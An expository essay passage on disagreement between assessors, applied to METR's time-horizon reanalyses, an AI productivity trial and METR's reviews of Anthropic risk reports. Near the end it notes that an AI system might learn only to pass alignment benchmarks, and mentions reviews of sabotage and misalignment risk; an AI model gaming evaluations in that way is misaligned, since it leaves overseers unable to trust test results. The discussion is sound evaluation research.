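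B and C have checked each other's calculations, so they don't have that reason to doubt themselves. In *Conciliation, Uniqueness and Rational Toxicity*, Christensen distinguishes two arguments for conciliation, only one of which depends on the suspicion that somebody has reasoned badly. Christensen explained in an interview with 3:16 AM that this suspicion is weaker if permissivism is true, because both people may have been rational. The other argument is that even a rational opinion can be wrong, and disagreement from someone who is equally likely to be right is a reason to think it is wrong.

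The room of ten shows how this works. Suppose you are 90% confident in your answer, and then learn that a randomly chosen colleague reached the opposite one. There are two ways this could have happened:

- You are right and have picked the only dissenter, which has a probability of 0.9 × 1/9 = 0.1.
- You are the dissenter, so whoever you picked was bound to disagree. This has a probability of 0.1 × 1 = 0.1.

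These are equally likely, so your confidence should fall to 50%. Titelbaum and Kopec stress that your original opinion was rational given what you knew at the time. It was also rational to keep it when you knew only that someone in the room disagreed. Your confidence should fall now because a person chosen at random turned out to disagree with you.

Levinstein (2015), in *Permissive Rationality and Sensitivity*, argues that permissivists should usually conciliate, though many philosophers have assumed they can be steadfast. Suppose Alice and Bob are equally rational and will soon see the same evidence, and Alice plans to ignore Bob's opinion whatever it turns out to be. Her plan makes sense only if she thinks his opinion will add no information about the truth once she knows her own. Levinstein compares this to a medical test that makes an earlier test redundant. Usually a weaker source still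 adds something, just as a poll of 500 people is worth having alongside a poll of 5,000. Alice would have to treat Bob as the redundant test, although she accepts that he is as rational as she is and she has no evidence that she is better at finding the truth.

Small disagreements can also add up. Levinstein imagines 500 unrelated claims. Alice gives each one a probability of 60%, and Bob gives each one 40%. Alice is then 99.9996% sure that more than half of the claims are true, while Bob gives this a chance of about 0.0002%. If they were steadfast, each might bet their life savings while admitting that taking the other side would have been just as rational.

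Levinstein's argument shows that Alice should move, but not how far. He also considers an argument that would require complete agreement. Suppose someone knows that their own prior is irrational, then learns that prior A is rational and adopts it. Next they learn that prior B is rational too. Had they learned these facts in the opposite order, they would have adopted B first. The order should make no difference, so A and B must give the same probabilities once both facts are known. Permissivism would then hold only among people who did not know which other opinions were rational.

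Levinstein suggests that permissivists can avoid this problem by treating a person's finding a prior convincing as some evidence that it is accurate. Some weather forecasters, for example, do better than others for reasons they can't put into words. But people who learned that they had acquired their prior at random would lose this reason for favouring it.

B and C can learn about the AI system from each other's opinions only if those opinions would have been different for a different system. If C uses a uniform prior for every new system, C would have said 50% whether this one handled unfamiliar inputs well or badly. That figure gives B no information about q, so B has no reason to move towards it. If C chose the prior after noticing something worrying about this particular system, B should take that prior seriously. Likewise, B's 10% is more informative if it reflects experience than if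 B uses it out of habit.

One of them may therefore have to revise their view more than the other. If C adopted B's prior, C would be giving B's opinion as much weight as eight clean passes on unfamiliar inputs. If they averaged their views, they would expect q to be 30% and the risk per input to be about 0.006. Averaging is only one way to combine opinions, and the case for equal weights depends on B and C having equally good judgment about q, which neither has had a chance to demonstrate.

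### What helps a community inquire

Cocchiaro and Trpin (2025), in *The puzzle of scientific disagreement*, observe that epistemologists often tell disagreeing peers to move toward each other's views, while philosophers of science often defend scientists who hold firm. Their main example is a dispute early in the COVID-19 pandemic between Neil Ferguson, who led Imperial College's response team, and Johan Giesecke, who advised Sweden's public health agency. Both relied on more or less the same data, mainly from China and Italy, but they disagreed about how deadly the disease was and whether strict measures would make much difference to deaths in the long run.

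Cocchiaro and Trpin reject several excuses for ignoring a peer. Underdetermination does not justify this, because a scientist whose opinion is rational still has reason to worry about its accuracy. Scientists also cannot stop treating a colleague as a peer simply because they disagree, since that would let them dismiss anyone. Ferguson said that most epidemiologists agreed with him, but much of the relevant research had not yet been peer reviewed. The epidemiologists he knew may also have shared his background, which would make their agreement weaker evidence.

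Cocchiaro and Trpin nevertheless see good reasons for scientists to hold firm. Historical cases and computer simulations suggest that a community is more likely to find the truth when its members pursue different ideas. If everyone conciliates early, the whole group may settle on a mistake. They conclude that scientists have reason both to conciliate and to hold firm, and that neither reason cancels the other. Holding firm makes more sense when researchers expect to gather more evidence, and conciliating when little new evidence is likely. They think Ferguson and Giesecke may well have been rational to hold firm, but they also cite studies finding that stricter measures would have significantly reduced the harm to people in Sweden.

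Dogramaci and Horowitz (2016) make a social argument for the other side in *An Argument for Uniqueness about Evidential Support*. As Smith explains, they think we call opinions rational or irrational to encourage people to follow the same reliable rules, so that everyone can trust what others report. Regulators could more easily rely on an assessor's stated confidence if all assessors followed such rules. Smith replies that a community with several methods would be harmed less if one rule turned out to be unreliable.

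B and C can give their community some of the benefits of disagreement without being steadfast. Suppose testers are about to collect unfamiliar inputs. C could usefully look for failures that B considers unlikely, but could do this just as well after lowering the estimate from 50% to 30%. Exploring different ideas is useful, so B and C have reason to run different tests, but this does not make either of their original probabilities more accurate. Being steadfast has even less benefit if the developer is going to release the system before anyone can run those tests.

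### Whether methods count as evidence

Uniqueness applies only to people who have the same total evidence, so a defender of uniqueness could try to argue that B and C are both rational because their evidence differs. They share the test results, the likelihood and Bayes' rule, but they have different priors. In *Uniqueness, Evidence, and Rationality*, Ballantyne and Coffman argue that anyone who accepts uniqueness must hold that a factor can affect which attitudes are rational for a person only by affecting that person's evidence. On that view, B's prior can affect what B should believe only if it gives B different evidence. B and C could then disagree without violating uniqueness, but only because they had never shared all their evidence.

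Knowing about a method is different from using it. C can know which prior B uses, why B chose it and how well it has worked before, and all of that can be shared evidence, but C still doesn't have to reason from B's prior. Shared methods are not shared evidence either. B and C both use Bayes' rule, but that alone doesn't show how often the AI system fails.

The distinction may not cover everything. The philosopher Earl Conee argues in *Rational Disagreement Defended* (2010) that two people who know they share all the relevant considerations can still rationally see themselves as having different evidence. Levinstein also allows that some evidence, such as the strength of a hunch, may be impossible to communicate. An assessor who relied on such a hunch might be rational, but nobody else could check the hunch.

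### When evidence bears on the assumption itself

The philosopher Richard Feldman, who defends uniqueness, argues that people who discover that others have different starting points need a reason to prefer their own. Titelbaum and Kopec offer permissivists two answers. The reason might be something other than evidence, such as a person's goals, or a starting point might not need a reason. Neither answer would reassure a regulator who had to choose between B's figure and C's.

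B and C can do better if they treat their priors as predictions about how failure rates on unfamiliar inputs vary from one AI system to another. Records from earlier systems would then be evidence about whose prior is better. Suppose one earlier system failed on 5% of unfamiliar inputs. B's prior makes a rate close to 5% about six times as likely as C's prior does. Three independent systems with that rate would favour B's prior by more than 200 to one. A single system with a 40% failure rate would favour C's by nearly seven to one.

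With such records available, B and C could no longer defend their priors just as different starting points. Even most permissivists would expect them to use the records or explain why not. If C still objected that this system is too new for the comparison, B and C could look for evidence on that too, for example by checking how well older systems' records had predicted newer systems' failure rates.

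At some point, the assessors may have no more relevant records to consult. A permissivist could then accept both B's and C's figures, while a defender of uniqueness might reject both as too precise. On either view, B could not report the 10% as a test result.

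## Different statistical models fitted to the same AI test results

Assessors A, B and C are invented, but real analysts have also drawn different conclusions from the same AI test results. METR, a nonprofit in Berkeley, California, measures the length of software tasks that AI systems can complete, and its chart shows that length growing exponentially. Forecasters use the chart to predict when AI systems could take over programming. According to Nguyen and Fithian's *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (2026), the chart also helped build support for slowing AI development.

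METR publishes much of the data behind its chart of the length of tasks AI systems can complete, so other analysts have fitted their own statistical models to the data. They largely agree on how fast that length has been growing, but disagree about how capable particular AI systems are and how the growth will continue.

### How METR calculates a time horizon

METR measures a task's length by how long a skilled person takes to do it. An AI system's 50% time horizon is the length of task that it completes in half of its attempts. AI systems usually finish tasks much faster than people do, so a system with a 12-hour horizon may not work for 12 hours.

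Most of the reanalyses use a version of the test with 228 tasks in 79 families of similar tasks. METR timed software engineers on the tasks and averaged the times of their successful attempts. It had no usable times for 29% of the tasks, so it relied on an expert's estimate for those. Each AI system typically attempted each task eight times, and a scoring program marked each attempt as pass or fail.

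In March 2026 METR published a study by Alex Barry, a statistician, of how much the results depend on the analysis. METR's standard analysis fits a logistic curve to each AI system's results. The curve can be written as

p = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β),

where p is the chance of success, t is the length of the task, and h and β are numbers chosen to fit the results. When t equals h, p is one half, so h is the 50% horizon. The slope β controls how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. Setting p to 0.8 and solving for t gives

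80% horizon = h × (1/4)^(1/β).

Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 had the longest 50% horizon when Barry wrote. Its fitted 50% horizon (h) was about 12 hours, and its slope (β) was about 0.6. Since (1/4)^(1/0.6) is about 0.099, those values give an 80% horizon of about 1 hour 11 minutes. With the same h and a slope of 1, the 80% horizon would be 3 hours.

### Different curves through the same results

A steep logistic curve predicts near-certain success on very short tasks. With a 50% horizon (h) of 12 hours and a slope (β) of 1, an AI system would fail a one-minute task only about once in 720 attempts. Real AI systems fail easy tasks more often than that, and the usual fitting method heavily penalises a curve that gives almost no probability to a failure that occurred. The best fit therefore has a shallower slope, which tends to raise the 50% horizon and lower the 80% horizon.

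Barry altered the data so that Opus 4.6 passed every task shorter than 15 minutes. The change could only improve the model's record, yet its 50% horizon fell from 12 hours to 9, while its 80% horizon nearly doubled to more than two hours. An assessor who looked only at the 50% figure would have concluded that the model had become less capable.

Barry then fitted eleven alternatives to the real data. One gave every AI system the same slope, and another assumed at least a 0.5% chance of failure on any task. Others replaced the logistic curve with a different formula or smoothed the observed success rates. For Opus 4.6, the reasonable alternatives differed by a factor of about 1.5 in the 50% horizon and 2 in the 80% horizon. The estimates for most other AI systems varied less. Opus 4.6 was closest to the limit of the test's task lengths, where there were few long tasks to fit the curve to.

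To compare the alternatives, Barry removed one family of tasks at a time, fitted each curve to the rest and predicted the missing results. The curve with a shared slope predicted them best, and several others, including METR's own, were roughly tied behind it. With a shared slope, Opus 4.6's 50% horizon is about 8 hours 20 minutes instead of 12 hours. The comparison is only weak evidence for the lower figure, because it covers the whole test and most of the tasks are much shorter than 8 hours.

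METR's earlier calculation also mistakenly included an extra term that made every slope too shallow. Removing it in March 2026 cut the 50% horizons of recent AI systems by up to 20%. That change corrected an error, whereas analysts can still reasonably choose between several of the curves.

### The choice of tasks and the human times

About 15% of the tasks are public, so a developer could have trained an AI system on them. Leaving them out changes most 50% horizons by only 5–10%, but it cuts Opus 4.6's from 11 hours 59 minutes to 7 hours 11 minutes. Nearly all the drop comes from a few AI research tasks on which Opus 4.6 did far better than its predecessor. Anthropic told METR it had not trained on any of the public tasks, and Opus 4.6 also does well on similar tasks elsewhere. Barry suspects the drop mainly shows how much a few tasks can affect the result.

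The human times are also uncertain. Barry estimates that 80% of individual timings are within a factor of about three of a task's true length, and 80% of expert estimates within a factor of four. The longest listed times are especially likely to be too high, because some tasks are among the longest only because their times were overestimated. This probably inflates the estimated horizons of the most capable systems.

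Barry estimated the size of this effect by adding more random error to the human times, measuring how the horizons changed, and extrapolating back to zero error. This gave Opus 4.6 a horizon of 7 hours 38 minutes, although Barry couldn't rule out a reduction anywhere from zero to 60%. Four curves that had given horizons between about 8.4 and 12 hours gave between 6.8 and 7.9 hours after the correction, so part of their disagreement came from errors in the data they shared.

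| Analysis of Claude Opus 4.6's results | 50% horizon |
|---|---|
| METR's standard analysis | 11 h 59 min |
| Same slope for every AI system | About 8 h 20 min |
| Corrected for errors in human times | 7 h 38 min |
| Public tasks left out | 7 h 11 min |
| Public tasks left out, human times corrected | 5 h 20 min |
| As above, with at least a 0.5% chance of failure on any task | 5 h 9 min |

METR's published interval for Opus 4.6, 5.3 to 66 hours, was much wider than most of these differences (Cotra 2026, *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*). METR calculates such intervals by randomly drawing task families, tasks and attempts from the existing ones, with repeats allowed, and refitting the curve each time. The interval therefore shows how much the horizon might have changed if METR had built other tasks of the same kind.

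Barry concludes that the choice of tasks matters more than the choice of analysis, and that reasonable alternative analyses generally give results inside the published intervals. This holds for each change made alone, but an assessor who combined several could get an estimate at the bottom of the interval or just below it, as the last row of the table shows.

When two assessors use the same tasks, any gap between their figures comes entirely from their analyses, so a wide interval doesn't explain their disagreement. But with an interval that wide, neither figure is precise enough for a gap of a few hours to mean much.

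More tasks can narrow the range of uncertainty. METR (2026) reported in January that a larger test had lowered the upper limit for Claude Opus 4.5 from 4.4 times the estimate to 2.3 times. But METR had timed people on only 5 of the 31 tasks that were at least eight hours long, so most of the human times for those tasks were still estimates.

### When the data favour another curve

Nguyen and Fithian found a clearer reason in the shared data to change the analysis. METR's formula assumes that each doubling of a task's length adds the same amount of difficulty for AI systems. Nguyen and Fithian instead estimated the shape of that relationship from the data, using one shape for all 26 AI systems.

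The relationship between task length and difficulty for AI systems was close to a straight line except between about 2 and 30 minutes, where it was nearly flat, so a 30-minute task in this test was hardly more difficult than a 2-minute one. Moving from a 3-minute to a 30-minute time horizon is therefore much easier than moving from 30 minutes to five hours, although METR's chart shows both as the same tenfold jump.

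Nguyen and Fithian tested their two statistical models on task families they had left out of the fit. Both had better average scores than the shared-slope logistic curve on all twelve measures. Most of the improvement came from AI systems with horizons between 2 and 15 minutes. For some of these systems, the new estimates fall outside METR's 95% intervals, so Barry's finding that alternatives generally stay inside them does not hold for every AI system.

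Barry had also tried flexible curves but found no improvement. Nguyen and Fithian think this was because METR's version fitted a separate curve to each AI system. They pooled the results across systems, which revealed a bend that one system's results were too sparse to show. An assessor who accepts the pooling has good reason to adopt their estimates, though the bend matters little for systems whose horizons are already many hours long.

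Their reanalysis does not challenge the exponential growth on METR's chart. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, likewise found that the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation of the analysis. The horizons were less stable, and taking account of people's failed attempts at the tasks raised them by 28–47%, whereas most of Barry's changes lowered them. If the human times were systematically wrong by as much as one person typically differs from another, the horizons would rise or fall by a factor of 2.3.

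The trend is more stable because an error that multiplies every horizon by the same factor doesn't affect the doubling time, though an error that grew with task length would. ErnestScribbler points out that METR may have had stronger engineers attempt the harder tasks, which could change the doubling time, and has asked METR for the data needed to check.

### The dispute over 80% horizons

Some analysts care more about the 80% horizon, since a system that fails half the time is of limited use. *(Updated) METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories*, an independent Bayesian reanalysis, argues that METR's 80% figures were about ten times too high. It uses a method from educational testing that gives each AI system an ability and each task a difficulty, which can differ between tasks of the same length.

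Tasks of the same length vary in difficulty, so an 80% horizon can be defined in two ways. The "typical" horizon is the length at which an AI system has an 80% chance of completing a task of average difficulty for that length. The "marginal" horizon is the length at which it completes 80% of all tasks of that length, whether easy or hard. Suppose one-hour tasks come in three equally common kinds, and an AI system completes 99% of the easy ones, 80% of the average ones and 17% of the hard ones. Its typical 80% horizon is one hour, but its marginal horizon is shorter because it completes only about 65% of one-hour tasks overall.

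METR reported an 80% horizon of about 15 minutes for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, an AI system from early 2025. The reanalysis put the typical horizon at 21 minutes and the marginal horizon at less than a minute. Its author argued that the marginal horizon was the useful one and that METR had reported something close to the typical horizon.

METR's statisticians accepted the first point but not the second. They replied that METR fits its curve to all the tasks of a given length, so the hard ones already lower its estimates. For one of the newest AI systems in the data, METR's figure was 42 minutes, compared with 110 minutes for the typical horizon and 5 for the marginal one. The author then conceded that it had been wrong to describe METR's method as typical, but maintained that METR's figure doesn't exactly match either definition.

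That concession settled what METR had calculated, but the value of the marginal horizon was still in dispute. One of the statisticians had built a separate Bayesian model that also used the marginal definition, and its 80% horizons for recent systems were about twice METR's. The statistician suspected that the difference came from tasks whose length had only been estimated. The reanalysis treats errors in those estimates as real variation in difficulty, which lowers the marginal horizon. The statistician's model calculates the horizon only for tasks that people have completed.

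Timing people on more of the tasks would help separate the two kinds of variation. The public data include only one time per task, and according to the reanalysis, estimates of 80% horizons depend heavily on priors for now.

### Four forecasts from one record

The same reanalysis fitted four curves to ability over time. Ability is on a logarithmic scale, so a straight line means the horizon doubles at regular intervals. On a quadratic curve, each doubling takes less time than the last. A power-law curve can speed up or slow down, and a saturating curve eventually levels off.

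All four fit the record about equally well. A standard score for predicting left-out results differed by at most about six points between them, and their accuracy was nearly identical. They lead to very different forecasts, shown here for the 50% horizon with 95% credible intervals:

| Growth curve | One-month horizon | 125-year horizon |
|---|---|---|
| Linear | September 2028 (March 2028 to May 2029) | July 2032 (June 2031 to October 2033) |
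| Power law | January 2028 (May 2027 to January 2029) | June 2030 (December 2028 to January 2033) |
| Quadratic | November 2027 (March 2027 to October 2028) | December 2029 (July 2028 to March 2032) |
| Saturating | Almost never | Almost never |

The reanalysis follows a forecasting group called the AI Futures Project in treating a 125-year horizon as the point at which an AI system could automate coding. Going from one month to 125 years takes between 10 and 11 doublings. On the linear curve, this takes 46 months, or about 4.4 months per doubling. On the quadratic curve, it takes 25 months, or about 2.4 months per doubling. The record does not show which pace will apply in 2029.

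Each interval describes the uncertainty that remains after someone has chosen a curve. Someone who considered both the linear and quadratic curves plausible would need a range from 2028 to 2033, and if they also allowed for the saturating curve, they would have to give some probability to the date never arriving. The choice between the two definitions of an 80% horizon has a smaller effect, delaying the 125-year crossing by 10 to 20 months.

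The record rules out some possibilities. Under the power-law curve, the results favoured accelerating growth over slowing growth. But the saturating curve fits about as well, and it only starts to level off later. The author also tried a curve on which ability becomes infinite at some date. The posterior for that date hardly differed from the prior, much as the clean passes left B's opinion about q unchanged.

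A METR researcher objected that the reanalysis had used only recent AI systems and that some of the curves might fit data going back to 2019 poorly. The author added the older systems, and the scores then differed by only about three points. None of the four smooth curves fit a visible bend in the older data well.

Thomas Kwa, a main author of METR's original research, described the same sensitivity in a January 2026 article for METR. Kwa thinks there is a good argument that growth will eventually accelerate, but says there is little data on how sharply. In the AI Futures Project's forecasts, the assumption about how sharply growth accelerates can alone move the arrival of an AI system that automates coding from 2028 to 2050.

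### What longer tasks can settle

METR has since updated the estimates these analysts were arguing over. In November 2026, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reported new evaluations of public AI systems. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), the update adds more open-ended tasks and tasks that would take people far longer than those in the original test, and it shows some capabilities still improving exponentially.

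The old test had no tasks longer than 30 hours, so the estimate for a system with a 12-hour horizon depended heavily on the success curve's assumed shape. Results from longer tasks bear directly on the dispute over that shape because they show how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. But researchers also need to recheck the shape with each longer test because, as Nguyen and Fithian point out, difficulty may not keep rising with length as it did on shorter tasks. It could level off again for a stretch or rise steeply.

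The linear curve predicts continued exponential growth, but such growth is not enough by itself to show which growth curve is right. The accelerating curves fitted the earlier data about as well, and their forecasts differ from the linear one mainly in later years.

Testing today's AI systems on even a thousand more tasks would not show how capable AI systems will be in 2029. Results from later systems will help distinguish the curves, because their forecasts soon diverge. If no system has a one-month horizon by the end of 2028, the quadratic curve will look much less plausible. Until then, policymakers have to choose a curve or plan for several.

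A 125-year horizon is also hard to interpret. Even counted in working hours, 125 years is more than 8,000 times the length of the longest tasks in the old test. Kwa notes that those tasks were all self-contained, whereas most work that takes people months involves collaboration. A three-year horizon could mean that a system can complete a three-year project with regular feedback from a manager, or that it can do so entirely alone. The results cannot be used to determine which meaning is correct, because the test has no tasks that involve working with a person over time.

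A related dispute concerns AI systems in use now. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compares the horizons implied by METR's chart with figures from OpenAI and Google on how AI systems perform in their staff's work. At 80% success, the implied horizons are 33 times OpenAI's figure and 41 times Google's. Naam calculated the implied horizons by converting scores on an index of many benchmarks into METR horizons, so the exact ratios depend on that conversion. But Newsroom America notes that OpenAI has also reported that its systems do worse on tasks set by its employees than on METR's original tasks.

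Earlier results also showed large differences between kinds of task. Kwa says that horizons for computer tasks that depend on vision were 40 to 100 times shorter than for software tasks. As with the unfamiliar inputs in the invented case, an assessor needs an assumption to apply the test results to workplace tasks. Testing more self-contained, automatically marked tasks would give a more precise measure of performance on tasks of that kind, but the assessor would still need that assumption.

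METR has also started collecting evidence from tasks that are hard to mark. In one of them, AI systems designed tests for other AI systems, and METR's staff judged none of the designs useful. The newest systems still came closer to METR's standard than those of a year earlier. Matt Putz of METR expects trends on such tasks to remain difficult to establish.

### One productivity trial and the trials nobody ran

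The same problem arises when researchers measure how much AI helps people. In early 2025, METR ran a randomised trial in which experienced open-source programmers did some tasks with AI tools and others without. Tasks took 19% longer with AI (95% confidence interval 2% to 39%). For someone with no prior opinion either way and no other evidence, those figures imply about a 98% chance that AI slowed these programmers down.

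A later Bayesian reanalysis asked what the trial implied about AI's average effect across many such studies. Other programmers, tools or ways of measuring time might have given a different result, so it divided the observed effect into three parts:

observed effect = average effect across studies + this study's departure from the average + sampling error.

A single trial gives an estimate of the sampling error but almost no information about how much effects usually vary between studies, so that information has to come from a prior. The reanalysis used a very broad prior, then two based on how much effects had varied within collections of economic and medical trials.

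| Source of the prior for variation between studies | 95% credible interval for the average change in time | Chance that AI slows people down on average |
|---|---|---|
| None, very broad prior | −66% to +247% | 66% |
| Economic trials | −56% to +193% | 72% |
| Medical trials | −37% to +132% | 79% |

An assessor who assumes that results don't vary between studies, and so applies the trial's result everywhere, can be very confident of a slowdown. An assessor who expects results to vary as much across AI studies as across economic trials should be much less confident. Adding tasks to the original trial would reduce only the sampling error. Separate trials with other programmers and tools would show how much the results really vary, and the priors borrowed from economic trials would matter less.

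METR (2026) began a second trial in August 2025, with 57 programmers and more than 800 tasks. Programmers returning from the first trial took 18% less time with AI, with an interval from 38% less to 9% more. New recruits took 4% less, with an interval from 15% less to 9% more. METR considers these figures unreliable because some programmers refused to take part if it meant working without AI. Between 30% and 50% of participants said they had held back tasks they didn't want to do without AI.

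The missing tasks were probably those on which AI would have saved the most time, so METR thinks the trial underestimates the benefit. As a hypothetical example, if AI cut the time for submitted tasks by 4% and for withheld tasks by half, and withheld tasks made up a quarter of the work, the true saving would be 15.5%. Nobody recorded the times for withheld tasks, so another analyst could assume a different saving and get a different total from the same trial. Recruiting more programmers on the same terms would leave that gap in the data. METR is considering other designs, including one that gives programmers fixed tasks so that they cannot choose which ones to submit.

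## Developers and outside reviewers reading the same risk evidence

METR also reviews the risk reports Anthropic publishes about its own AI systems. Two of its 2026 reviews covered automated research, meaning research and development that AI systems do themselves. Both times, METR and Anthropic agreed that the risk of catastrophe was low. They disagreed first about whether Anthropic's evidence supported that conclusion, and later about whether AI had sped up the company's research enough to cross a warning threshold Anthropic had set for itself.

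### The same conclusion from different evidence

In its February 2026 risk report, Anthropic argued that there was very little risk of a catastrophe from Claude Opus 4.6, or any less capable Anthropic system, automating research in any field. Its main evidence was a survey of 16 staff. METR's *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* accepted the conclusion but found the evidence inadequate.

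METR objected to the survey's small sample, framing and coarse answer options. Anthropic had also counted one missing answer as a "no". METR cited its earlier research on how poorly people answer such questions. In its 2025 productivity trial, for example, programmers thought AI had sped them up by about 20% when it had slowed them down.

The miscount probably mattered least. If all 16 people had answered "no" and were a random sample of the staff, a 95% confidence interval for the share of all staff who would say "yes" would run from zero to 17%. With only 15 answers, it would run to 18%. A bigger survey would narrow that interval but wouldn't show whether staff opinions are a good guide to what the AI system can do.

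METR also objected that Anthropic's argument considered whether AI could fully automate research, when AI might greatly speed up research, and so add to the danger, well before then.

If METR had relied only on Anthropic's original report, it would probably have disagreed with the conclusion. It agreed because of evidence that had appeared since the release of Opus 4.6. METR's own evaluations indicated that the system could not do research in key fields, and nobody had publicly reported that it had automated any of those fields. METR therefore accepted Anthropic's conclusion but rejected its argument, which someone who saw only the two verdicts could miss.

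Anthropic gave METR non-public material for that review and for a review of a separate report on the risk of sabotage by Opus 4.6. METR's *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* was based on an unredacted copy and found that Anthropic had generally presented its evidence clearly, although more analysis would have improved some parts. Some disagreements of this kind end quickly. METR (2026), for example, received a revised sabotage report in March and expected Anthropic to update the public version to match.

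Reviewers sometimes see only the developer's argument. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) based their *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* entirely on Anthropic's internal report of August 2026, and called the review relatively lightweight. Anthropic could have vetoed or redacted it but did neither.

Full access to the test results would still leave open some questions about alignment, meaning whether an AI system's aims and behaviour are what its developers intended. Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, notes that good scores on alignment benchmarks are hard to interpret because training may have taught the systems only to do well on the benchmarks. A well-behaved system and one that had only learned to pass could get the same scores on any number of these tests.

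### A warning threshold of two

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy sets out how the company plans to manage risk as its AI systems become more capable. One of its thresholds is for "dramatically accelerated progress due to AI". According to Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, the version in force since July 2026 has two conditions:

- Anthropic observes or expects overall progress in capabilities at twice the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much to the research.
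- The increase is plausibly due to AI automating research, and not to faster growth in computing power or other inputs.

In the August report, Anthropic said publicly that AI had made its research significantly faster but not yet twice as fast (Benzinga, *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns*, 2026). METR also read a private version. According to *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026), Anthropic's central estimate in that version was just below two. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low, but wrote that the true figure could plausibly exceed two. METR calculated from the private figures that one leading indicator implied an acceleration of 1.97, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

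In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (November 2026), METR agreed that catastrophic risk from the AI systems Anthropic had on July 15 was low, but thought those systems had plausibly crossed the early-warning threshold by then.

These positions are closer than they sound. Someone who thinks there is a 40% chance that the acceleration exceeds two can truthfully say both "probably not yet" and "plausibly already". A regulator would treat the two statements differently, but both are consistent with the same evidence and the same estimate. The choice between them depends partly on whether a false alarm or a late warning would be worse. If the threshold is meant to give early warning, there is a good case for acting before anyone is sure it has been crossed.

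### Measuring the acceleration

METR published a longer study alongside that review, *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). The equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff spent eleven weeks examining Anthropic's internal data and held about fifteen interviews. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that METR took no payment, though Anthropic let METR use its AI systems for free for the work. METR did not ask to try the unreleased systems.

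Most of the METR team concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its AI systems on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. A multiple of 1.3 or 3 would not have surprised them.

Their public evidence comes mainly from Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score. Like the Bayesian reanalysis of METR's time horizons, the index estimates an ability for each AI system and a difficulty for each benchmark. *Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)*, a summary of the method, explains that analysts detect acceleration by fitting two connected straight lines to the scores over time. If the slope is b₁ before the bend and b₂ after it, the acceleration is

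b₂ / b₁.

With the bend in October 2025, METR's main analysis gave a ratio of 1.9, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Brinsa explains that the interval accounts for uncertainty in each system's score but not for the choice of systems. When METR changed its assumption about how task difficulty is distributed, it got ratios from 1.1 to 2.9, and most of the alternatives fitted the data about equally well. Copas and Eguchi described this situation, in which an analyst cannot tell from a good fit which answer to report.

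The ratio fell to 1.4 when METR included AI systems from all developers. Bot Mutiny reports two possible explanations from METR. Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, which would make its later progress look faster than it was. Or Anthropic may tune its systems to benchmarks less than other developers do, in which case the comparison could understate Anthropic's progress.

The ratio also depends on how fast Anthropic was improving before the bend. METR's later trend is about 29 points a year, so a ratio of 1.9 implies an earlier trend of about 15. If the fair baseline were 17 points a year, the ratio would be 1.7. This matters because Anthropic may have had an unusually slow period before late 2025, and the policy compares current progress with the fastest sustained past rate, not the average.

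Other analysts have questioned the shape of the trend. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, points out that someone who saw only Anthropic's public systems could argue that scores jumped once, when the larger Claude Mythos arrived, and otherwise rose at the old rate. In this case, adding the scores of unreleased systems narrowed the disagreement, because they made that view hard to defend and raised the estimated acceleration from about 1.7, in an earlier Anthropic document, to 1.9.

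It did not rule out a jump combined with a smaller acceleration. In *dprkay's Shortform* (2026), dprkay, an outside reader, used Claude to redraw METR's published graph with different trend lines. Allowing a jump at Mythos gave a later slope 1.63 times the earlier one, and starting the new trend ten weeks later gave a ratio of 1.69. dprkay suspects METR is right about the current pace, but that the acceleration for much of 2026 was closer to 1.5.

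| Analysis | Pace relative to the earlier rate |
|---|---|
| METR's calculation from Anthropic's private August report | 1.97 |
| METR's main analysis of the index | 1.9 (1.5 to 2.8) |
| METR's alternative assumptions about task difficulty | 1.1 to 2.9 |
| METR's analysis with all developers' systems | 1.4 |
| dprkay, with a jump at Mythos | 1.63 |
| dprkay, with a jump and a ten-week delay | 1.69 |

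Nearly everyone in this dispute thinks Anthropic's progress has sped up, and many of the estimates differ by only a few tenths. Even so, analysts with similar estimates can disagree about whether the acceleration exceeds the threshold of two. If we treat METR's main interval as a rough set of probabilities, there is a little under a 40% chance that it does. With a proportionally equal interval, an analyst who estimated 2.1 would put the chance at a little over 60%, and one who estimated 1.4 would put it at only a few percent. If all three had to answer yes or no, only the analyst who estimated 2.1 would say that Anthropic had crossed the threshold, although that analyst and METR have almost the same view of what is happening.

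### How much of the acceleration is due to AI

The policy's second condition is harder to assess, because a trend in scores does not show what caused it. METR was confident that faster growth in training compute did not explain the acceleration. It estimated that AI accounted for about 80% of the increase by October 2026, and that other factors probably played a large part in late 2025. Brinsa describes the 80% figure as subjective and notes that Anthropic's staff had no consensus on AI's share. One researcher thought hiring was probably the biggest factor.

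The pseudonymous writer nostalgebraist suggests a different cause in *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, a discussion thread begun in 2024. OpenAI's pace of progress roughly doubled in 2024, around the time it introduced systems trained to reason at length before answering. No one credited AI coding agents with that change, because the agents weren't yet good enough. Anthropic's pace showed a similar doubling only in late 2025. On this account, both companies got the same boost from large-scale reasoning training, but Anthropic got it later.

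The bend that METR found fits both explanations. More benchmark scores from the same period would measure the bend more precisely but would not show what caused it. Internal records of which changes improved each AI system could help identify the cause, and so could a slowdown in progress. If reasoning training caused a one-time change in pace, further improvements in coding agents should not keep increasing the pace. METR saw internal evidence about causes but could not publish its reasons for the 80% estimate, so readers don't know how strongly that evidence counts against nostalgebraist's explanation.

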